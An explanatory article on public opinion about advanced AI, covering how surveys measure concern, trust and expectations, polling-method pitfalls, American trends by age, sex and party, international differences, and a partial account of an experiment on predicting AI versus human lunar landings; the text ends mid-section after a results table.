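# Public attitudes toward advanced AI: fear, trust, predictability and control

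## How surveys measure opinion about AI

Public attitudes toward advanced AI are what ordinary people feel, expect and want from artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Pollsters call such systems expert-level, superhuman or superintelligent. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that a database at Purdue University holds 1,872 questions about AI from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023. Two sound surveys from the same country and month can still appear to contradict each other because the pollsters asked different questions or found their respondents in different ways.

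### Five kinds of question

Survey questions about AI can measure concern (how worried people are) or expectation (how likely they think something is). They can also measure trust, the belief that a system, person or institution will do its job well or act in one's interest, depending on the wording. Questions about delegation measure whether people think AI should make a decision, with or without a human who can overrule it. Questions about policy preference measure what people think governments or companies should do.

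An invented respondent shows how far apart the answers can lie. Ruth is a bookkeeper of 58 who uses a chatbot most days.

| Kind of question | What the pollster asks | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you that AI will take over from humans? | Very worried |
| Expectation | How likely is that in your lifetime? | Unlikely, perhaps one chance in fifty |
| Trust | Do you trust your chatbot to give correct answers? | Mostly |
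| Delegation | Should AI decide on loans, with no human able to overrule it? | No |
| Policy preference | Should the law on AI be stricter? | Yes, much stricter |

Ruth's views are consistent. A one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe is reason enough for both worry and laws, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. She trusts a product she has tried but worries about a far more powerful system. Yet one pollster could count her among those who fear an AI takeover and another among those who doubt it will happen.

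A single questionnaire can measure several kinds of opinion. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers surveyed American adults in February and March 2026. They asked how worried people were about losing work to AI (concern), whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much (policy preference), and whether AI's impact on the country over ten years would be positive or negative (expectation). The last question measures only a general expectation, since respondents judge AI's overall impact without estimating the probability of any particular event.

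In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) warned that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" as synonyms, although the terms mean different things. "Trust", for example, can mean confidence that a system works or confidence in the company behind it. Surveys also rarely measure feelings directly, so many headlines about fear are based on questions about something else. Dreksler and colleagues classed 88% of the questions in the Purdue database as about knowledge or belief, 7% as about behaviour and only 4% as about emotion.

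### Who answers

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, draws addresses at random from a list of all US homes and writes to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer, according to its *Q&A* on threats to polling. An opt-in panel lets people sign up, often through an advertisement that promises a reward, and costs much less. Among 112 studies of AI opinion whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

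Both kinds of survey usually need weighting, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose that people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of respondents. Each respondent without a degree then counts as 1.5 people, and each graduate as about 0.67. Pollsters do this for several traits at once. In a Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) gave every opt-in respondent a starting weight of 1, adjusted the weights until the sample matched census figures for age, sex, education, race and region, and then trimmed the most extreme weights.

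Weighting cannot correct for a difference between respondents and the public that nobody has measured. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, give the example of a political poll that few less-educated people answer. If those who do answer are unusually interested in politics, giving their answers more weight makes the sample look more interested in politics than the country is. A poll on AI would go wrong in the same way if the older people who answered it were mainly those at ease with computers.

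Enns and Marshall dispute the idea that a probability sample is a mark of quality. The most rigorous American probability surveys now get answers from roughly 1.6% to 3.4% of the people they approach; Pew Research Center (2026) reported 3% for an AI survey of 3,488 adults. Before the 2020 presidential election, all 81 probability polls in one collection overstated Joe Biden's vote. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys. In their own count for 2024, probability polls did slightly better until they restricted the count to the more transparent pollsters. Pew's position is closer to theirs than their argument suggests. Its *Q&A* says that opt-in polls can give similar results when the aim is to measure all adults' opinion on one topic, and that the serious errors occur among young adults and in estimates of rare behaviours and beliefs. A good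 opt-in poll can therefore serve for a question that divides the country about evenly, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many people hold an unusual view, such as wanting an AI to govern them.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of random sampling. Pollsters normally quote it at 95% confidence, which means that if they repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn purely at random, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*.

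Weighting usually widens the margin, because a sample in which some people count double holds less information than its headcount implies. The design effect measures the loss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults and reported a design effect of 1.68, so the sum runs:

0.98/√1330 × √1.68 = 0.0269 × 1.296 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The sample of 1,330 people was about as precise as a purely random sample of 790. Smaller groups have larger margins of error. Annenberg interviewed people in two waves, of 659 and 671, with margins of 5.0 and 4.9 points. Only 115 respondents were political independents, and their margin is about 12 points, assuming the same design effect. Comparisons between polls are also less certain than single results because both figures can be off. If two polls each have a margin of 3.5 points, their results must differ by about 5 points before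 the change means much.

The margin of error covers only the error that comes from random selection. It doesn't account for people who refused to answer or misread the question. On an opt-in panel, nobody knows each person's chance of being selected, so a published margin of error rests on the assumption that weighting has made the sample behave like a random one.

### What the wording does

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a tendency called acquiescence. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) measured it by repeating a 2020 experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, judged a claim about an election campaign, and the other half judged its negation. Without acquiescence, the share accepting the claim should equal the share rejecting its negation. The gap was about 15 percentage points in the original survey,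 12 in a 2025 repeat on the same online marketplace, and 5 on a better panel. Some of the support for an agree-or-disagree item such as "AI will one day control humanity" therefore comes from acquiescence.

Cruz and colleagues recommend forced choice, in which the respondent picks between two stated positions. This removes the tendency to answer "agree", but respondents still tend to favor whichever answer comes first. When Mercer offered opt-in respondents two positions on undocumented immigrants, 43% chose the stricter one when it came first and 34% when it came second. Careful pollsters randomize the order, which at least cancels the effect across the sample.

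Forced-choice questions also hide doubt. Whether people admit to doubt depends heavily on the subject and the options offered. In the Annenberg survey, 1% were not sure whether the government had regulated AI enough, but 33% were not sure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. When the researchers asked about new data centers nearby and offered "neither" as an answer, 30% chose it and nobody was unsure. Adding a "not sure" option does not make the other answers more reliable, either. Cruz and colleagues offered it to a random share of respondents, and on their better panel, question wording affected answers most when the option was included.

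Leaving out neutral answers can make a survey result misleading. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 43% of respondents said AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would show that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but would omit the largest group.

Choices about wording, question order and answer options matter most when the sponsor wants a particular result. The polling firm Langer Research warns that question wording "opens the door to manufactured data". Without lying, a group campaigning for regulation can describe a catastrophe before asking about a law, and an industry body can mention cures for cancer before asking its questions. The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, publishes polls on AI. Results from any such group may be good, but they mean little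 until a reader has seen the full question, the items before it and all the answer options.

### Inattentive and automated respondents

Opt-in panels pay people per survey, which attracts some who click through the questions as fast as they can. In November 2024, Mercer included four trap questions in a survey of 11,114 opt-in panelists. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Such respondents tend to answer "yes": 7% of the sample did so on at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on a similar test in probability panels. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced that share from 7% to 1% and the average effect of answer order from 7 points to 3. Matching people to voter records, a more expensive check, made the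 results worse, mostly because it removed honest respondents who preferred not to give their names.

If a tenth of an opt-in sample claims to have been to space, a finding that 8% of such a sample would welcome an AI takeover is very weak evidence of real support. Results for young adults need extra caution, since bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30.

A newer worry is that AI programs fill in the questionnaires. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found in 2025 that they could do so undetected, but researchers dispute how often they do. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else, and concluded that careless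 humans did several times more damage than agents did. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built its detector. Outsiders cannot inspect the detector, an objection Westwood raised in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. A rival preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person.

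Part of the gap may come from counting different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a single survey, and programs that remain in a panel under a false identity. They argue that nobody has shown the third kind operating at scale. (Gordon and Rothschild worked on both papers, and both have ties to Prolific.) Chatbot help is common where people must write, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use near one third in text-heavy online piecework. Polls consist mostly of boxes to tick, so respondents are less tempted to use a chatbot. Both prevalence studies find that platforms differ enormously, so knowing which panel a survey used is more informative than knowing that it was conducted online.

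Fake respondents are little threat to probability panels, mainly because they would earn so little. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* estimates that someone running five fake accounts on opt-in panels might make $30,000 a month, while someone cheating on Pew's panel would make $22.

### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Survey answers about AI depend on what respondents think of as AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, and robots and science fiction got 8%. When YouGov had Americans choose from a list of ten technologies in August 2023, robotic automation led with 20% and text generators got 13%. The shift toward chatbots is probably real, but its size is unclear because YouGov's list may have prompted some answers, while Pew's question was open-ended. Chatbots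 already featured prominently when YouGov let people answer in their own words.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected some 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Comparisons with robots became more common over that period, as did comparisons with teachers and friends, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer.

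Old and new polls are hard to compare, even where the wording is identical, because people may now picture something different when asked about "AI". In 2018 it made little difference whether researchers wrote "AI" or "robots" when asking which applications used the technology, according to the review by Dreksler and colleagues. That may no longer be true. If worry about "AI" fell between two polls, people might have grown calmer, or they might have begun to picture a program that drafts their emails instead of the Terminator. Differences between age groups are ambiguous in the same way, since in YouGov's poll people over 45 were more likely to think of robots, while younger adults were more likely to think of text generators.

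Opinion about advanced AI is even harder to measure. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find that almost none of the empirical studies in their review covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every area. Pollsters generally have to describe it in the question, and respondents who have never thought about the subject have little else on which to base an answer.

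## Whether people fear or welcome AI

Pollsters seldom ask about advanced AI by name, but they have asked Americans how they feel about AI in general every year since 2021. These general questions provide the longest record of whether people fear or welcome AI, though the answers mostly reflect reactions to familiar AI, such as chatbots. Pollsters measure fear mainly by asking whether people are concerned, and welcome by asking whether they are excited or think AI does more good than harm.

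### How the question changes the level

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey run with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both.

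Other pollsters offer no middle answer. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% said AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite.

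Questions about speed produce higher figures still. AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that 27% thought the pace about right. Opinions about speed are an imperfect measure of fear, since someone can look forward to AI and still want it to arrive more slowly.

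The highest figure for concern comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March. Interviewers asked about concern and excitement separately, and 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned while 35% were very or somewhat excited. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both concerned and excited.

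| What the pollster asked | Source and date (2026) | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited | Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| More harm or more good | Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Impact on society over 20 years | Pew Research Center, February | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
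| Harm or good in your daily life | Quinnipiac University, March | 55% | – | 34% |
| Costs or benefits greater | The Washington Times, on NBC's poll, February–March | 57% | – | 34% |
| Good or bad for society | ABC News, October | 57% | – | 42% |
| Too fast or too slow | Labow, for AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the spread comes from whether the question offers a middle answer. When people could say that harm and good balance out, about 40% were negative and at most 18% were positive. When they couldn't, the negative share was about 17 points higher and the positive share rose even more, often by around 25 points. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in other ways, such as whether they ask about today or 20 years from now. Still, it suggests that people who choose the middle answer lean slightly positive when they have to pick a side.

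Strong feeling is another matter. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% said it was extremely good.

### The American trend

Pew's series is the longest. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Pew reworded the question after the first survey, but nearly all of the rise came later, between two surveys with the same wording, in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the figure has stayed within the margin of error.

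In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Napolitan News Service (2025) found a similar pattern among registered voters. The share who called programs like ChatGPT bad for America fell from 34% in June 2023 to 28% in July 2025, then rose to 40% by December.

Two pollsters found that attitudes toward AI had become less negative, but Pew did not. This may be because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while the others ask them to judge its effects. Someone can stay uneasy about AI for three years and still conclude in the second year that it has done little damage so far. On Gallup's measure, Americans were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023, so it is misleading to call the latest rise in negativity a record.

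Quinnipiac recorded the sharpest recent change. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. More of the increase seems to have come from people who had been undecided than from people who had expected AI to do more good.

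General opinion may have stopped moving during 2026. Across Annenberg's full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no real change. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves, so a difference between the results is unlikely to come from a difference in who was asked. The survey does seem able to detect shifts in opinion, since opposition to new data centers near people's homes rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

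The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly also barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% seven months later. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

### Bad for society, good for me

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of people said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, a gap of eight points. Half said it was good for them personally. Together, these results imply that at least 7% or so of Americans believe AI is good for them but bad for society, though the true share could be much higher.

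Other polls also found people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over 20 years and 16% expected it to affect society positively. When asked about its effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported that 50% of voters in a Fox News poll called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society in general.

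In Quinnipiac's polling, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it would make their own obsolete. This looks like an example of optimism bias, the tendency to think that misfortune will strike others, but both groups could be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, and nine in ten workers would still keep theirs.

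Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Optimism bias can't explain this gap either, because neither question was about the respondents themselves. Respondents probably connect "society" with things outside any one person's life, such as elections or the reliability of the news, and so count harms that they would leave out when thinking of an individual.

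In Pew's February survey, the gap between the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on society and the share expecting one on themselves was narrowest among those 65 and over, at 35% and 28%. Among adults under 30, the shares were 48% and 37%. This counts against another possible explanation for the gap, that retired people feel safe from a technology that threatens jobs, because the gap should then be widest among older people.

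Personal experience is a more likely explanation. In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. People can judge a chatbot by what it does for them, but must judge AI's effect on the country largely from the news. This would also help explain why Quinnipiac found that a majority expected harm in their own daily lives. Quinnipiac asked what AI will do, while ABC asked whether AI is good or bad, and people can be content with the AI they use now but doubtful about future AI.

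### What people hope for and what they fear

Annenberg's researchers asked Americans about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life over ten years, covering some areas in each survey wave. Medical research and discoveries was the only area where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). Among the other areas, government services came closest to an even split, with 24% positive and 31% negative. Personal privacy ranked lowest, with 6% positive and 69% negative, just below children's safety online and jobs.

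People are less enthusiastic about AI in health care than about its use in medical discoveries. Quinnipiac found Americans divided, with 43% expecting AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expecting more harm than good.

The October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll makes hope look scarcer than it is because none of the four possible benefits reported is medical, and medical benefits are what Americans hope for most. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a New Hampshire radio outlet's copy of the ABC story, reports that 34% of respondents saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 30% that the United States would dominate the technology, 20% that people would become more productive and 13% that AI would create many new jobs.

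However, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

Only 20% saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, which is oddly low given that 30% had told Pew that chatbots already made them more productive. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, that 30% is roughly six in ten users. The ABC question set a higher bar by asking about a "big chance", but the gap may also be another case of people rating AI's effect on others below its effect on themselves.

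Fear for jobs is the most consistent worry, and it is growing. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac found 70%, up 14 points in a year. Gallup's respondents still rated AI worse than people at every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 polls, such as driving and giving medical advice, although by smaller margins than before. They may expect job losses anyway because they think employers will accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

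### Are the old or the young more worried?

Polls appear to disagree about whether older or younger people are more negative about AI. The AI Policy Institute has reported that 73% of Americans aged 65 and over were concerned about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and over.

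Timing explains most of the conflict. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives Pew's figures for adults under 30 in 2021 and 2024, Tynes's news story *Pew* gives those for 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives those for the latest year.

| Group and answer | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
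| Under 30, more concerned than excited (Pew) | 31% | | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| All adults, same question | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29, more harm than good (Gallup) | | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| All adults, same question | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |

In 2024, adults under 30 were 12 points less likely than the general public to be mainly concerned about AI, but two years later they were three points more likely. The AI Policy Institute's 41% for young adults is close to Pew's 39% for 2024, and its age pattern fits a poll taken in 2023 or 2024. A new poll would be unlikely to find the same pattern. In Gallup's surveys, young people moved from well below the average to well above it at almost the same time.

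Bad data cannot be the main cause of the age pattern. The AI Policy Institute uses online opt-in polls, which are known to be less reliable for young adults, but Pew found the same pattern in 2024 with a probability sample.

The size of the age gap still depends on how the question is worded. Generations now give similar answers when asked how they feel about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) and 39% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) were very concerned. Younger adults are more negative than older ones when asked what effect AI will have. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

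Even that difference partly reflects how many people in each group were unsure. In Pew's February survey, 48% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest expected AI to harm society, a gap of 13 points. But 21% of the oldest were not sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were about 52% and 44%, a gap of about eight points.

Polls disagree about how attitudes toward AI vary with age. Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Pew found hardly any difference by age in February, and AP-NORC found more concern among the young in September. Fox polled only registered voters, and young people who register may differ from those who don't.

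It is also unclear which age group worries most about AI's effect on jobs, because polls conflict. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z was the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%. Two months later, CBS News (2026) found younger Americans less likely than older ones to expect job losses. CBS used YouGov's opt-in panel, which may explain the difference. But Gallup, which used a probability-based panel, also found 18-to-29-year-olds less pessimistic about jobs (75%) than people aged 45 to 59 (84%).

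Young people have turned against AI, but it is less clear why. Their expectations about work worsened over the same period. In 2026, Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Fear of losing their own jobs seems to be a weaker motive. Only 26% of employed members of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials. That result excludes young people still looking for a first job, who may have the most to fear.

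Negative views of AI may also reflect a broader discontent. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that fewer than half of Americans aged 18 to 34 had a neutral or positive view of capitalism. A single poll cannot show whether general discontent worsened opinions of AI or worries about AI added to the discontent.

### Women and men, Democrats and Republicans

Polls consistently find that women are more negative about AI than men. In Pew's February survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to harm society, and 68% of women and 58% of men thought it was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac found the widest gap on health care, where 53% of women and 36% of men expected more harm than good. Lack of experience no longer explains much of the difference in attitude, which remained as the gap in overall chatbot use closed between 2024 and 2026. Women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots (47%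 and 50%), although men are more likely to use them every day.

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. The gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to a Pew analysis, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By the fall of 2026, Democrats were clearly more negative. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society.

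President Trump's influence is the obvious explanation. He has promoted the industry and called warnings about AI a "hoax", and partisans often adopt their party leader's position or reject the opposing leader's. The timing fits, but none of these polls tests the idea directly.

The size of the party gap also depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a gap of seven points. In the same poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Most of the remaining Republicans were somewhat concerned, so the parties disagree more about how much to worry than about whether to worry.

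### Why some countries are more hopeful

Americans and Italians were the most worried about AI in a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in October 2025, with 50% in each country more concerned than excited. Australia, Brazil and Greece were close behind, and South Korea had the lowest share, 16%. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally, and only 16% were more excited than concerned.

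Ipsos has found far more optimism about AI in parts of Asia than in North America. In its 2024 survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, while 40% agreed in Canada and 39% in the United States. A study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, carried out around the start of 2025, found a similar division in trust, with 57% of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

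The usual explanation for differences between countries is economic, but it has exceptions. On this account, people in fast-growing countries have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes, while many in North America associate it with closed factories and stagnant pay. Yet South Korea is rich and its people have little concern about AI, while Brazil is much poorer and its people are about as worried as Americans. The explanation also fails among individual Americans, since those with higher incomes are more likely to expect to gain. In Pew's February survey, 34% of people with upper incomes expected AI to benefit them personally and 24% expected it to harm them, compared with 17% and 32% of people with lower incomes.

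A second explanation is familiarity. The Melbourne researchers found that people in emerging economies used AI more and had more training in it. American polls also link use to optimism. In Annenberg's poll, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. YouGov (2026) found that 62% of Americans who had seen others use AI, but had never used it themselves, expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. However, people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. Young Americans use chatbots far more than older Americans do and have still come to like them less, so use alone does not make people like AI.

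Culture, or something else passed on through families and communities, may partly explain attitudes toward AI. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's February survey more likely to expect AI to help them (41%) than to harm them (20%). The difference persists when Pew's researchers account for sex, age, income and education. Asian Americans live in the American economy and can follow American news, so conditions in Asia today cannot fully explain it. But "Asian" covers people with roots in very different countries, and Pew interviewed only English speakers among them. In addition, 70% of them use chatbots, so it is again hard to separate use from attitude.

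Government messages could also shape attitudes. China's leaders present AI as a route to national strength, and the country's media rarely contradict them. Some respondents in China may also be reluctant to criticize a technology the state promotes. This explanation works less well for South Korea, where the press is free to criticize AI companies.

Part of the contrast comes from the surveys themselves, because international pollsters often interview people online. For a study that Google commissioned, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults over the internet in each of 21 countries, including India. Online surveys can reach nearly all adults in Canada, but in India they miss the many people who are rarely or never online. Ipsos cautions that its samples in countries such as China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. If these people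 resemble their American counterparts, they are also the most likely to be optimistic about AI.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may inflate the Asian figures further, because the Ipsos item asks people to agree with a favorable statement and the habit is stronger in some countries than in others. If it explained the whole gap, the same Asian countries would also be the most likely to agree that AI makes them *nervous*, but the highest shares tend to come from English-speaking countries. Pew also finds the United States among the more worried countries, and it interviews people by telephone or face to face in most countries and doesn't use an agree-or-disagree format for this question. It is therefore fairly certain that Americans worry more than people in most countries, but the 40-point gaps in the Ipsos data probably exaggerate the difference.

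## Whether people expect AI to be predictable

Some of the worry about AI may come from a feeling that nobody knows what it will do. Polls rarely test this directly, and "predictable" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to pay her firm's suppliers. She might want to know several things about the agent.

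| What Ruth wants to know | Her question |
|---|---|
| What the system will do | Which invoices will it pay first? |
| Whether it will succeed | Will it pay them all correctly? |
| Why it acted as it did | Why did it hold one payment back? |
| How AI will affect society | What will happen to bookkeepers? |

Knowing one answer doesn't guarantee knowing the others. A chess player facing a strong program can't guess its next move but can be nearly certain that it will win. Ruth could learn from the agent's record that it pays 99 invoices in 100 correctly and still not know what order it will pay them in. Even if she could predict every step it takes, its effect on her profession might surprise everyone.

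Pollsters seldom ask whether people can foresee what an AI system will do. Their questions about predictability are mostly about AI's effects on society. Academic research has a related gap. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), much of the work on how people perceive AI's risks concerns social harms such as bias, and assumes that the tools work correctly.

### What Americans expect of AI's consequences

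The University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey is unusual because it asked about good surprises as well as bad ones. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "have unintended consequences that are harmful", and 51.7% that it will have "unintended outcomes that are valuable". The summary uses "outcomes" for both items, but the results table uses "consequences" for the harmful one, which may sound a little darker. The figures imply that at least 21% of respondents agreed with both statements.

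Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed that there would be harmful consequences, compared with 6% for valuable ones. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflates the totals for both items, but it is less likely to explain the 18-point gap between the totals. A bigger problem is that unintended consequences can still be foreseen. For example, a medicine's side effects are unintended, but the manufacturer lists them on the leaflet.

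A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 came closer to asking about predictability. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of a probability sample of 4,446 adults said AI will have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". Because the statement combines unpredictability with lack of control, people who expect only one of them have no good way to answer. They might expect surprises that governments will eventually deal with, or foreseeable job losses that nobody can stop.

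News coverage made the finding harder to interpret. Futurism wrote that 67% believed AI would have consequences beyond our control, leaving out "unpredictable". Government Technology reported that 67% were afraid of "uncontrollable consequences" and 14% were not, presenting an expectation as a fear. The press release summarizes the question, so it does not show the exact wording. If respondents read only "uncontrollable", the poll belongs with those on losing control of AI and does not measure whether people expect AI to be predictable.

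The Wisconsin survey also included items related to the other meanings of predictability. Of its respondents, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images and music, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33.3% disagreed. This was the survey's closest item to a question about behavior, though a system that follows an instruction can still do so in a surprising way. Only 24.5% agreed that the systems are transparent about how they produce content. That item concerns the reasons for their output, as does a German survey's item on AI explaining its decisions.

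Among respondents, 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53.3% said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. Most Americans therefore know that chatbots make mistakes. Testing whether they can predict when a chatbot will make one requires experiments.

### Predicting whether an AI will land a spaceship

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can tell whether an AI is about to succeed. In June 2022 they recruited 119 students in Zurich to play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. Each student played 30 practice rounds and landed successfully in about one in ten on average.

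The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. The researchers paid for correct guesses on two random landings and gave no feedback during the task. They chose the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often. However, humans often steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground between them.

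One group of students knew who was flying. Their guesses were more accurate for the human, whether the landing succeeded or failed.

| Correct guesses, students told who was flying | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Landings that succeeded | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Landings that failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

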